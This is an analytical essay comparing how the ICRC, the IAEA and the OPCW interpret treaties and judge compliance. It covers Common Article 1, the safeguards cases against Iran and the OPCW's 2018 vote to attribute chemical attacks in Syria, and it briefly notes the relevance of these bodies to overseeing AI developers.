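
The words "ensure respect" did not appear in the 1929 Conventions (Lieber Institute, *Common Article 1 of the 1949 Geneva Conventions*), and the negotiators in 1949 hardly discussed them. Hill-Cawthorne (2023), in *Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions*, describes the exchange. Italy's delegate complained that the phrase was either redundant or a new concept in international law. Delegates from Norway, the United States, France and Monaco took it to mean respect by the population as a whole. The ICRC's delegate replied that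 states should do all in their power to have the Conventions' basic principles applied everywhere, and the discussion ended there.

The ICRC has become firmer about Article 1 since 1952, when it wrote that if one state fails in its obligations, the others "may, and should, endeavour to bring it back to an attitude of respect", which sounds like advice. The 1960 volume on prisoners of war dropped the "may". A Dutch foreign ministry lawyer, speaking at a conference of the Belgian Interministerial Commission for Humanitarian Law, counted four paragraphs on Article 1 in the 1952 commentary and 74 in the 2016 one.

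In those 74 paragraphs, the ICRC treats the duty as binding. States must not encourage, aid or assist violations by others, and they must do everything reasonably in their power to prevent and end violations. How much this demands depends on the gravity of the breach, the state's means and its influence over the offender. A state that makes a reasonable effort is not responsible if the effort fails. The ICRC also extended Article 1 to civil wars, which the 1952 volume had excluded.

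When Henckaerts defended the wide reading in 2016, he paraphrased the 1952 Commentary as stating that other states "must" try to bring an offender back into compliance. The original wording was weaker, so his paraphrase makes the ICRC's position look more consistent than it has been.

The United States objected within weeks. In April 2016 Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, said, "we do not share this expansive interpretation". Canada, Israel and the United Kingdom have since opposed it too. The scholar Frits Kalshoven, who had often worked with the ICRC, argued for a much narrower reading in 1999, and scholars including Michael Schmitt and Sean Watts reject the wide one today.

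*Article 1 Respect for the Convention*, a critical guide to the 2020 version from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy, sets out several objections to reading Article 1 as a duty to act on others' violations. The Conventions specify elsewhere when states must do this, such as by prosecuting or extraditing those who commit the gravest crimes. These detailed rules would be odd if Article 1 already made every state answerable for everything. A legal interest shared by all states gives each of them a right to complain, which is different from a duty to act. And after seventy years, the ICRC could not cite one state that had taken the supposedly obligatory measures on its own.

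Hill-Cawthorne answers that a general duty can exist alongside specific ones, and that states seldom accuse each other of breaching Article 1 because another state's failure to protest rarely harms them directly. His main evidence is how states vote. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 7, with 21 abstentions, to call on all parties to ensure that Israel respects the Fourth Convention, citing Article 1. In 1997 it had gone further, referring to the parties' "obligations" under the article. Critics reply that, under the Vienna rules, later practice counts fully only if it shows that all the parties agree. Hill-Cawthorne cites human rights courts that relied on the practice of a large majority even when the state before them had always objected.

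The objectors have not been consistent either. According to Just Security, the United States answered an ICRC questionnaire from the early 1970s by saying that every party to the Conventions had a duty to use its "moral suasion and influence" on those at war. In 1990 it voted for a Security Council resolution that called on the parties to the Fourth Convention to ensure that Israel respected it, "in accordance with article 1". The Just Security writer had considered the ICRC's reading unsupportable and likely to backfire, but admits that the American answer made him hesitate.

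The evidence supports some parts of the ICRC's reading better than others. Most of the votes concern a single conflict, and governments may have cast them without much thought about Article 1. The votes mainly support a duty to respond to violations already under way. Hill-Cawthorne concedes that recent practice often leaves out the duty to prevent violations, which is the most demanding part of the reading because it requires states to act before a violation occurs.

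The International Court of Justice has moved some way towards the ICRC's reading. In its 2004 opinion on the wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, it held that every party to the Fourth Convention must ensure that Israel complies with it. In April 2024 the Court refused Nicaragua's request for emergency orders to halt German arms exports to Israel, but it reminded all states of their obligations when they supply arms to a party at war. The arms seller in the example could no longer count on that court to accept the narrow reading.

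After the first wave of criticism, the ICRC added an account of the opposing views to its 2020 Commentary, though it still called its own reading the prevailing one. It kept that reading in 2025. EJIL: Talk!'s *Key Common Provisions and Protection of Civilians in the 2025 Commentary* describes the latest version, in which the ICRC lists measures from diplomatic pressure to arms embargoes and expects states to assess the risks before providing weapons, training or intelligence.

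### What judges do with it

Anyone can write a commentary. In the middle of the Second World War, Alfons Waltzog, who worked for the German air force's court-martial, published one for the officers and officials of Nazi Germany. An ICRC lawyer who reviewed it found that it reflected German trends and personal opinions, and often departed from the spirit of the Conventions. Judges have good reasons to prefer the ICRC's commentaries. The ICRC is neutral in war and has watched armies apply these treaties for over a century. It also uses the same method of interpretation as a court, so a judge can check each step of its reasoning and reject any that fails.

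In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the US Supreme Court considered whether a military commission at Guantánamo Bay could try Osama bin Laden's former driver. Common Article 3 of the Conventions allows sentences only from a "regularly constituted court". The majority drew on Pictet's Commentaries to interpret that phrase and to give the article a wide scope, and ruled against the commission. Two of the dissenting justices also cited the Commentaries. The tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia have used them too, as has Colombia's special court for crimes committed in its civil war. Of the judgments the ICRC lists as examples, only the Colombian one is more recent than 2016, so the list mostly shows how courts regarded the old series.

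Other courts have not followed the Commentary. In 2017 Canada's Federal Court rejected a law professor's challenge to exports of armoured vehicles to Saudi Arabia, which was fighting in Yemen. The professor had relied on Article 1, but the court appeared to think that the article did not apply to a civil war like Yemen's, contrary to the Commentary published the year before. Hill-Cawthorne notes that the court gave no reasons.

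British forces in Afghanistan held Serdar Mohammed, a suspected Taliban commander, for more than three months in 2010. The ICRC's view was that humanitarian law contains an inherent power to detain people in a conflict of that kind. The English Court of Appeal considered this view in 2015 and rejected it. When the case reached the UK Supreme Court, the majority found authority for detention in Security Council resolutions instead. Lord Reed, who dissented, cited an ICRC Commentary with respect but still found no power to detain in humanitarian law. He used the specialists' work but reached his own conclusion, as the International Court of Justice does with expert committees.

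### The quarrel over customary law

The ICRC met stronger resistance when it went beyond explaining treaties to reporting on customary law. Customary rules bind states even without a treaty, because states generally follow them and accept them as law. No official text lists these rules, so whoever compiles a list has a great deal of influence. An international Red Cross conference, in which governments take part, gave the ICRC a mandate to report on the customary rules of war.

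According to Völkerrechtsblog's *A Question of Authority and Risk* (2025), the resulting study took ten years and involved more than 100 experts. Forty-seven national teams gathered evidence of what states did and said, and six other teams covered international sources. In 2005 the ICRC published 161 numbered rules, with the evidence in separate volumes.

In November 2006 John Bellinger and William Haynes, the chief lawyers of the US State and Defense Departments, wrote to the ICRC, arguing that many of the study's rules rested on too little state practice. They said the study relied too much on military manuals and other documents and too little on what armies do in combat, and that an army may put an instruction in its manual as a matter of policy, without believing that the law requires it. They also thought the study gave too much weight to statements by the ICRC itself and by campaign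 groups, and too little to the practice of states with the most experience of war.

Henckaerts, one of the study's editors, replied in 2007 that the researchers had looked at conduct in combat, but that conduct alone does not reveal the rule. If an air force bombs a hospital, the bombing alone does not show whether the government claims a right to do so, and what the government says afterwards is part of the evidence. He wrote that the ICRC's own statements had only reinforced conclusions that rested on state practice. He added that all states have a say in the law because any of them may find itself at war.

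Henckaerts has the stronger argument on combat practice. Giving extra weight to the states that fight most would also let the armies that the law restrains set their own limits. But the United States was right about the manuals, and the study's format makes the problem worse. A short numbered rule looks equally certain whether the evidence behind it is overwhelming or modest, and lawyers often cite the rule without opening the other volumes. The United States (2022) recalled its concerns about the study in comments on a separate UN project about the environment and war, and again asked for more evidence from military operations.

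Völkerrechtsblog's article nevertheless advises the ICRC against a new edition for now, arguing that reopening the text would invite states to attack rules they have come to accept. This may be sound tactics, but it means the study has become harder to correct as states have accepted its rules. The treaty Commentaries carry less of this risk because readers can always compare them with an agreed text.

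### Money, secrecy and the absence of a verdict

Governments provide most of the ICRC's money through voluntary contributions, and for decades the United States gave more than any other. In June 2005 the Republican policy committee of the US Senate accused the ICRC of trying to expand international law and of working against American interests, and asked the Bush administration to reconsider funding it. The ICRC later published its wide reading of Article 1 and has repeated it in every update since, so the threat does not seem to have changed its legal views. This is probably partly because donors have no vote in the Assembly and value the ICRC's other work, such as visiting their own captured soldiers. But donors can also hurt the ICRC without meaning to influence its views. It cut its 2026 budget by 17 per cent as governments reduced aid spending.

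Confidentiality protects the ICRC in a different way. Its delegates get into prisons largely because they report what they see to the authorities in private. In February 2004 they gave the US-led coalition a report on the abuse of prisoners in Iraq, including at Abu Ghraib. The public saw it only in May, after someone leaked it to the *Wall Street Journal*. Courts have accepted the need for this secrecy. In 1999 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia refused to hear a former ICRC interpreter whom the prosecution wanted to call.

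This secrecy has helped the ICRC collect observations from inside wars and prisons that no university could, and the Commentaries draw on them. But outside readers cannot check the confidential files, and have to trust that the commentators used them fairly. A commentator on AI developers' policies would start with no such archive.

The ICRC also avoids public verdicts. In its Commentaries, it explains what a rule requires but doesn't find named parties in breach. It has on rare occasions condemned a government openly, as it did Myanmar's in 2007, but only after grave and repeated violations and when private talks had failed. If it condemned governments regularly, they would have less reason to let its delegates in.

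Other bodies therefore have to apply the law to particular wars. The UN's fact-finding mission for Sudan invoked Article 1 when it recommended that other states stop all material support to the warring parties and extend the arms embargo on Darfur to the whole country. One of the mission's members wrote the EJIL: Talk! article on the 2025 Commentary.

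## Dividing the work between inspectors and a voting board: the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) finds named states in breach of their agreements, which the ICRC avoids doing. The secretariat, a staff of inspectors and analysts under a Director General, establishes what a state has done with its nuclear material. The Board of Governors, a political body of 35 member states, then votes on whether the state broke its agreement. Anyone who proposes an "IAEA for AI" has to decide whether it should have a political board like this as well as inspectors.

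### What a state lets the Agency check

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognizes only five members as nuclear-weapon states. Every other member must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which lets the IAEA check that the state keeps its nuclear material out of weapons. These agreements follow one model from the early 1970s. In Iran's agreement, published by the IAEA as *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), the government accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that Iran does not divert the material to nuclear explosives.

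The method resembles a stock audit. Iran must keep accounts of its uranium and plutonium and tell the Agency how its plants are designed. Inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements and samples, and rely on seals and cameras between visits. The formal result is the amount of material unaccounted for in each part of the system, with a margin of error.

Iran kept some protections. The Agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and it must guard commercial secrets. Iran can also turn down individual inspectors, although repeated refusals go to the Board if they hold up inspections. In September 2023, Iran barred several of the Agency's most experienced inspectors.

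### From the inspector to the Security Council

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, sets out what should happen when inspectors find a problem:

1. The inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board.
3. The Board calls on the state to remedy "forthwith" any non-compliance that it finds.
4. The Board reports the non-compliance to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly.
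5. If the state does not put things right within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off nuclear assistance and ask for supplied equipment back. The members may also suspend the state's rights in the Agency.

Findlay (2015) reviewed every case up to that year in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* and concluded that none had followed this procedure, although the word "shall" in its first four steps makes it look automatic.

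Suspicions usually move up the Agency slowly. An inspector who finds a discrepancy first asks the plant's operator about it. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the matter goes to a section head, a division director and then the deputy director general for safeguards, who decides whether to raise it with the Director General. Whether to report a discrepancy is partly a matter of judgment. In North Korea in the early 1990s, inspectors found a gap of 60 grams between the declared material and their own results, although the Agency technically counted only gaps of 100 grams or more as discrepancies. After some argument, the staff told the Director General anyway. North Korea had been evasive, and at least one inspector strongly suspected it of hiding more.

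The Director General may then try to settle the case privately with the government. This spares the state embarrassment if it made an honest mistake, and the Agency embarrassment if its staff were wrong. It also gives one official, whom the Board appoints, a good deal of control over which cases the Board sees.

Once a case reaches the Board, no member has a veto. A compliance finding needs only a simple majority, not counting abstentions. Some seats go to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the rest go to members elected from each region. The Board can do little to enforce a finding, though, and any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can block sanctions there.

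### A finding that nobody has defined

The Statute does not define non-compliance, and the word appears in neither the NPT nor the model safeguards agreement. The secretariat's glossary calls it a violation of a safeguards agreement, but the glossary has no legal status, as Alvira (2026) notes in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*. Carlson (2022), who used to run Australia's safeguards office, argues in *IAEA safeguards* that the term should cover only a breach of something central to the agreement, because under the Statute every case of non-compliance goes to the Security Council. Under the glossary's definition, that would include a laboratory that forgot to declare a few grams of uranium. Carlson's definition would exclude such a case, but it leaves the Board to decide which breaches are serious enough.

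Under Article 19 of Iran's agreement, the Board may also report the state if the Agency is "not able to verify" that all the nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. It is enough that inspectors cannot rule out diversion; they don't have to prove it, which would require something like tracing missing uranium to a weapons workshop. According to Carlson, the negotiators chose the Article 19 wording because they doubted that the Agency could ever prove diversion in practice. The Board must still consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

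Article 19 covers too much if read literally. Fisher and Mayhew (2023), in *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration under Safeguards Agreements*, point out that the Agency would probably be unable to verify anything at a plant in a war zone, whether or not the government had something to hide. The article also doesn't specify how sure the Board must be. Carlson proposes the balance of probabilities, so that the Board could not infer diversion merely because it did not know what some material was for. That standard would be sensible, but the Board's 2025 and 2026 resolutions on Iran do not state any standard of proof.

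Article 22 lets a state that thinks the Board has misread its agreement take the dispute to arbitration, unless the dispute is about a finding under Article 19. The negotiators excluded those findings because they wanted to leave that judgement with the Board. In arbitration, the state and the Agency each choose one arbitrator, those two choose a chairman, and the decision binds both sides. Fisher and Mayhew found that neither a state nor the Agency had ever used the clause. It could still settle a smaller dispute, such as how far a government may hinder inspectors in their daily work, but it does not help a state suspected of hiding material. The agreement is a contract between the state and the Agency, so when the Board makes a finding under Article 19, the governing body of one party judges the other, and nobody reviews the result.

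### Iran before the Board

Iran has been through the procedure twice. In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building undeclared nuclear plants, and by November 2003 inspectors had established that it had concealed nuclear work for many years. The United States wanted the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, to call this "non-compliance" because it expected that word to oblige the Board to report Iran to the Security Council. France, Germany and Britain were negotiating with Iran and wanted to avoid a referral. Findlay (2016) recounts in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* that ElBaradei asked the Agency's lawyers, who advised that he could choose his own wording and that "breach" meant the same thing. He wrote "breaches", the Board used the same word, and it did not report Iran to the Security Council then.

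A year later the three European governments persuaded Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, on condition that they kept its case out of the Security Council. That deal collapsed in the summer of 2005, after Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's election as president. On 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance. The Europeans had wanted the Board to report Iran to the Security Council at the same meeting but dropped the idea when Russia and China objected, so the Board did not do so until February 2006. The Security Council then ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) records that Iran did not comply with most of the provisions in the resolutions of 2006 to 2010. A nuclear deal suspended those resolutions in 2015, and they came back into force in September 2025.

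The second case began in 2019. Inspectors had found particles of processed uranium at places Iran had never declared, and Iran's explanations did not satisfy them. In a resolution of 12 June, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 constituted non-compliance. It separately found, under Article 19, that the Agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. It then postponed the report to the Security Council. China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against the resolution, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025).

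Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in later that month. The vote can hardly have caused the campaign, which was too large to prepare in a day. However, Alvira cites reports that Israel timed the strikes to follow the finding and used it as grounds for war. The finding could not support that, because the Board complained that Iran would not account for what was left of a secret programme that had ended in the early 2000s. It had not concluded that Iran was building a bomb.

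| Date | What the Board decided | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Found non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 February 2006 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 June 2025 | Found non-compliance, put off the report | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Demanded an account of the uranium stockpile and access to check it | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Repeated the findings, put off the report | 21 | 3 | 10 |
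| 9 September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The Agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025 for their own safety, and Iran suspended cooperation. The two sides later agreed on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites. JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025) gives the vote on the Board's November resolution. Iran responded to the resolution by cancelling the agreement, according to Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025).

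By September 2026 Iran had been at war with the United States and Israel again for more than six months. On 9 September the Board adopted resolution GOV/2026/61, which instructed the Director General, Rafael Grossi, to send the Board's findings and his latest report to the UN Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Council action as unlikely because Russia and China voted against the resolution and can veto it.

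### Iran's objections

Iran, Russia and China jointly declared that the report "lacks a legal basis". This is a weak reading of Article XII.C, because the Board must report any non-compliance it finds. The four Western sponsors relied on that duty in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). But in the same speech they listed the meetings at which the Board had put off the report, in June, September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026. Carlson reads the Statute as leaving no choice about whether to report, but the Board treated the timing as a diplomatic tool for fifteen months, which makes it harder to present the final step as a formality.

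Esmaeil Baghaei, the Iranian foreign ministry's spokesman, went further and said that Iran had never been in non-compliance, because the supposed violations resulted from the American and Israeli attacks. That cannot be true of the June 2025 finding, which the Board made before the bombing began and which covered the previous six years. His argument is stronger against the later complaints. IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) gives the Agency's last estimate of Iran's most sensitive stock as 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade. The Agency has been unable to verify that stock since the attacks.

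Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, argued that safe access to the bombed plants was "materially impossible". Carlson explains that the model agreement lets a state temporarily limit access on safety grounds if it promptly arranges other ways for inspectors to do their work. Iran has instead made its cooperation conditional on a wider diplomatic settlement. It has also refused to send updated accounts of its uranium, although doing so would not require anyone to enter a damaged building. This refusal is understandable, because a list of where the uranium is would be very useful to anyone planning to bomb it, and the safeguards agreement lets the Agency share such details with the Board, where the United States has a seat.

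Another Iranian argument, published in Iran Daily, is that the destruction of the plants calls for an amended agreement, and that arbitrators or the International Court of Justice could settle any dispute about interpretation. An amendment needs the Agency's consent as well as Iran's. In its June resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), the Board stressed that Iran could not change or suspend the agreement alone. How far a war excuses a state from its reporting duties is a real legal question that a tribunal would be well placed to answer, but the Board's finding under Article 19 probably prevents the dispute from reaching one.

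### South Korea, Egypt and the charge of double standards

Iran also accuses the Agency of double standards, and South Korea's case is the best test of that charge. In August 2004 the South Korean government told the Agency that scientists had used lasers in 2000 to make enriched uranium, though only about 200 milligrams, without declaring it. Inspectors then learned of undeclared uranium conversion and of experiments in the early 1980s on separating plutonium. The government said it had not known about or authorised any of the experiments.

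ElBaradei reported "a matter of serious concern" and used neither "non-compliance" nor "breach". The Board passed no resolution. Its chair said in November, summing up, that members shared ElBaradei's concern, but that the quantities were not significant and nothing indicated that the experiments had continued. Egypt's case reached the Board a few months later. Egyptian scientists had failed to declare some nuclear material and had irradiated small samples in research reactors. Again the Board did not call for a report to the Security Council or find non-compliance.

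Carlson defends both outcomes. He presumes that undeclared material may be part of a weapons effort, so the burden is on the state to explain it. The Board can then consider how much material there was, whether it fits a plausible route to a bomb, and whether the state cooperates. He sees poor training and weak regulators in South Korea and Egypt. Iran, by contrast, had hidden a long series of activities and kept changing how far it would cooperate.

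Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the safeguards department in 2004, thought South Korea was clearly in non-compliance and that politics had influenced the Board. He pointed out that South Korea had refused the Agency's requests to visit its laser centre in 2002 and 2003, and that in 1999 it had not admitted to the plutonium experiments. South Korea did lobby in Washington against any comparison with Iran and North Korea. The United States, which had wanted Iran's breaches to go to the Security Council automatically, then told the Board that South Korea's were not worth reporting.

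So the charge is partly true. Iran's breaches were graver and justified a harsher response, but that does not explain why South Korea escaped a finding altogether. The Board had a milder option, which it had used with Libya in March 2004. Libya had confessed to a secret nuclear weapons programme and was helping to dismantle it. The Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only", as it had done with Romania in 1992. If the Board had treated South Korea the same way eight months later, it would have applied the same definition of non-compliance to every country without bringing in sanctions.

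### Correct declarations and complete ones

A state can account for every gram of uranium it has declared and still be running a secret plant. Inspectors therefore distinguish between a correct declaration, in which everything listed is as described, and a complete one, which leaves nothing out. For decades the Agency mostly checked correctness. It began to look much harder for omissions after the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq was found to have pursued nuclear weapons in secret facilities on the same sites as its declared ones.

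Daniel Joyner, an American law professor, argued in the early 2010s that the Agency had exceeded its powers. In his view, the Agency has only the authority a state grants it by agreement, and a comprehensive safeguards agreement lets it verify only that the state has not diverted declared material. He argued that the Agency cannot establish that nothing undeclared exists unless the state accepts an Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors wider access. He reasoned that nobody would have needed the Protocol if the basic agreement already covered this. Iran signed a Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. Joyner objected even more strongly to the Agency's inquiries into suspected weapons design work that involved no nuclear material.

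Some of the wording supports him. The formal result of an inspection is a figure for unaccounted material, and that figure makes sense only for material that somebody has entered in the accounts.

The Agency replies that Article 2 gives it "the right and the obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in peaceful activities, and that the Board has repeatedly confirmed since 1992 that this includes undeclared material. Carlson adds that Article 19 refers to material "required to be safeguarded", which is a wider category than the material a government chooses to list. On the narrow reading, a state could escape the ban on diversion by not declaring the uranium it meant to use. Fisher and Mayhew treat the Additional Protocol as a set of extra tools for a task the Agency already had.

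The Agency has the stronger case on nuclear material. The narrow reading would defeat the purpose of the NPT, and the Vienna rules take a treaty's purpose into account. The Agency's appeal to the Board's statements is less persuasive, because the Board speaks for only one of the two parties to each agreement. The NPT's members, including Iran, provided better support when they agreed by consensus at their 2000 review conference that safeguards should verify both correctness and completeness. Joyner's objection about weapons design is harder to dismiss. Findlay answers it with precedents from Iraq and South Africa and with the observation that no other international body could have done the work, which is more of a practical defence than a legal one.

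The argument resumed over the state-level concept, under which the secretariat assesses each country as a whole. A team combines inspection results with satellite images, published sources and intelligence, considers how that country might obtain a bomb, and plans its inspections accordingly. From 2012 Russia and several other governments complained that the secretariat had developed this approach without the Board's approval and that the approach invited political judgements. The secretariat issued a long explanation in 2014, promising to use objective factors and to stay within each state's legal obligations. The worry was reasonable, because an overall impression of a country, unlike a measurement of missing plutonium, depends partly on who has been talking to the analysts.

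### Money, staff and other people's intelligence

Under the Statute, each member "should" give the Agency whatever information the member judges helpful. Governments with large intelligence services therefore choose what the inspectors learn from them, and when. In 2003 American and British specialists visited more than ten sites in Libya without telling the Agency. ElBaradei learned of the visits only when the two governments announced Libya's confession that December. He berated their intelligence officers at his home.

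Governments can also supply bad information. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Agency received documents that supposedly showed Iraq buying uranium from Niger, and its staff recognised them as fakes. Checking is harder when inspectors cannot visit the sites. In a 2011 report on suspected weapons work in Iran, the secretariat called the information it had received "overall, credible". Findlay thought the phrase sounded like an American intelligence agency grading its sources, and had not seen such language in an IAEA report before. Iran had long complained that it could not examine the original documents, some of which the Agency had no permission to hand over. An accused state that cannot see the originals cannot properly test the evidence, even if the inspectors have tested it carefully.

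The Agency had about 2,500 staff in the early 2020s and a regular budget of roughly €400 million a year, of which safeguards took more than a third. Members share the cost on a scale based on their UN contributions, and the United States pays about a quarter. Members can also contribute voluntarily. The budget needs a two-thirds majority, so more than a third of the votes can block it, but finding a state in breach takes only a simple majority.

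Staff may not take instructions from any government, and member states promise not to try to influence them. The Director General serves a four-year term under the Board's control. Member states that fall two years behind on their payments lose their vote. Stephanie Liechtenstein (2026) reports in *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* that arrears kept one of the Board's 35 members out of the September vote on Iran.

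### What the division protects, and what it costs

The secretariat kept to ElBaradei's 2003 choice of words. Findlay found that it never used "non-compliance" about Iran or in the cases that followed, and in 2026 Grossi still wrote only that the lack of access was a matter of "compliance with the NPT Safeguards Agreement". Australia had objected that leaving out the word was a political judgement, when the secretariat's advice to the Board should have been purely technical. Findlay reports this objection but prefers the practice. An inspector who declares a breach in effect takes a side in the vote, whereas governments on both sides can use a factual report. By contrast, the members of the OPCW later had its staff name those responsible for chemical attacks.

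The division partly protects the inspectors. Iran's allies can denounce a resolution as political without disputing any measurements, and the Agency can keep asking for access afterward. But the division does not stop Iran from accusing Grossi of partiality, and its protection also fails when the Director General acts politically. Peter Jenkins, Britain's governor on the Board in 2005, recalled that ElBaradei, then Director General, openly wanted to save the members from a step he opposed. In his November 2003 report, ElBaradei had written that there was "no evidence" linking Iran's hidden work to weapons, although his inspectors had not finished checking. The United States accused the Agency of dismissing important facts, and the secretariat's credibility became part of the dispute.

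The drawback is that the Board's findings are selective. A finding shows that the facts were serious enough and that a majority was willing to act on them. When there is no finding, an outsider cannot tell which of the two was missing. Each year the secretariat gives governments a Safeguards Implementation Report on inspections in every country, but the Agency does not publish it in full. In 2015 Findlay recommended publishing the full report, with more detail on individual states. Readers could then compare the states that the Board condemned with those it did not.

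## Naming who broke the rule: the OPCW

In 2018 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) gave its staff the job of naming whoever had carried out chemical attacks in Syria's civil war, a more exposed job than the IAEA's inspectors have. The staff have since named the Syrian air force for six attacks and the jihadist group Islamic State (ISIL) for one.

The OPCW, in The Hague, oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and has 193 members. Each has promised never to use chemical weapons, and to declare and destroy any it owns. All the members sit in the Conference of the States Parties, the OPCW's principal organ. Between the Conference's sessions, an Executive Council of 41 members takes up doubts about compliance. The Technical Secretariat, under a Director-General, employs the inspectors.

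Syria joined the Convention in the autumn of 2013, shortly after an attack on suburbs of Damascus with the nerve agent sarin. It handed over the stockpile it had declared. Within months there were reports of helicopters dropping chlorine cylinders on opposition-held towns. Syria could keep chlorine because it has many lawful uses, but under the Convention any toxic chemical becomes a weapon once somebody uses it to harm people.

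### A mission that could not say who

In 2014 the Director-General set up the Fact-Finding Mission to look into these reports. Al-Bab (2020), a website on Middle Eastern politics, contrasts the mission's narrow role with that of the team that later identified culprits. The mission's investigators interviewed casualties and medical staff, sent samples to laboratories and judged how likely it was that someone had used a chemical weapon. They could report that a cylinder had fallen from a helicopter but not whose helicopter it was, even though the rebels had none. Syria had agreed to the mission on those terms and would probably have refused broader ones.

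In August 2015 the UN Security Council, with Russia's support, created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify, as far as feasible, the people, groups or governments behind the attacks, and ordered Syria to cooperate. The mechanism attributed six attacks, including three in 2014 and 2015 to the Syrian armed forces and two to ISIL, at Marea in 2015 and Umm Hawsh in 2016. The sixth was the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017, which reportedly killed around 100 people. The Trench, a specialist blog on chemical and biological weapons, quotes the mechanism as "confident" that Syria was responsible.

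By then Russia had turned against the mechanism. It vetoed a renewal on 24 October 2017 and two more drafts in November, when the mandate ran out. Kalamanov (2018), the head of Russia's delegation to the OPCW, said in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* that the investigators had worked remotely, ignored the rules on handling evidence and taken the opposition's word. He blamed Western governments for blocking a reformed mechanism that Russia, China and Bolivia had proposed. Some of the criticism of methods deserved an answer, but Russia cast its first veto two days before the Khan Shaykhun report came out.

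### Eighty-two votes to twenty-four

The governments that wanted the work to continue took it to the OPCW, where no member has a veto. The Conference tries for consensus first. If there is still no consensus after a 24-hour delay, it decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting.

Britain and 30 other countries submitted a draft decision to a special session in June 2018. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, records that the Conference defeated all five proposed amendments and then passed the draft by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. Abstentions do not count as votes, so the sponsors needed 71. Russia correctly pointed out that 111 of the 193 members had not supported the decision, but the Convention does not require a majority of all members.

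In *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), the OPCW's Conference instructed the Secretariat to "put in place arrangements to identify the perpetrators" of attacks in Syria. The instruction covered cases where the Fact-Finding Mission had found use or likely use and the joint mechanism had not issued a report. The Director-General could also help any other member identify those behind a chemical attack on its own territory, if that member asked. The Conference acted on the view that the Convention already allowed all this without amendment, so the vote was in effect an interpretation by majority. WTO members have the power to adopt interpretations this way but have never used it.

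Russia thought the majority was rewriting the treaty. Before the vote, Kalamanov warned that the plan would turn a technical organisation into a "quasi-prosecutory, police, and medical forensics agency". Afterwards, he argued that no organ of the OPCW had a mandate to assign blame, and that members could create such a mandate only by amending the Convention under Article XV. He also said that only the Security Council could coerce states, and that attribution was part of coercion.

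Both routes that Russia considered lawful gave it a veto. It could block action in the Security Council, and under Article XV a single vote against an amendment at an amendment conference is enough to defeat it. Russia also had a more direct interest in opposing the decision, which condemned the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury that Britain had blamed on Moscow. These interests don't make its legal argument wrong, and states do join treaties on the understanding that a majority can't later add to what they signed.

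Orakhelashvili (2020) makes the most careful version of the argument in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties*. He points out that a vote that follows the rules does not give an organ a power it lacks, as the International Court of Justice held in 1996 when the World Health Organization asked it about nuclear weapons. An organ may do things its treaty doesn't mention, but only if they belong to a kind of activity the treaty gives it. The Court accepted UN peacekeeping on that basis in 1962, as a form of settling disputes peacefully.

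Orakhelashvili finds no basis for attribution in the Chemical Weapons Convention. In his reading, verification checks whether a state has declared what it possesses, not what it did in a war. He adds that the Secretariat's job is to assist the other organs and report its doubts about compliance to them, and that the Conference reversed this by giving the question to the staff. He says it also gave them a "blank cheque", with no safeguards and no power to enter a country that refused them. He concludes that the decision exceeded the Conference's authority and does not bind the members.

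He concedes, though, that attribution is not inherently outside the OPCW's purpose, that the Conference might have been able to set up its own attribution body, and that the Security Council has no monopoly on establishing responsibility. That leaves the narrower question of whether the Conference could give this task to the Secretariat.

Article VIII answers it fairly directly by requiring the Secretariat to carry out "those functions delegated to it by the Conference and the Executive Council". Orakhelashvili quotes the clause but gives it little weight. His division between possession and use is also too neat, because the Convention's Verification Annex has a part on investigating alleged use. That part requires inspectors to report any information that might help identify the origin of the weapons. The 2018 decision borrowed this language in calling for "all information potentially relevant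 to the origin". The Secretariat's reports go to the Executive Council, which keeps the power to take up non-compliance.

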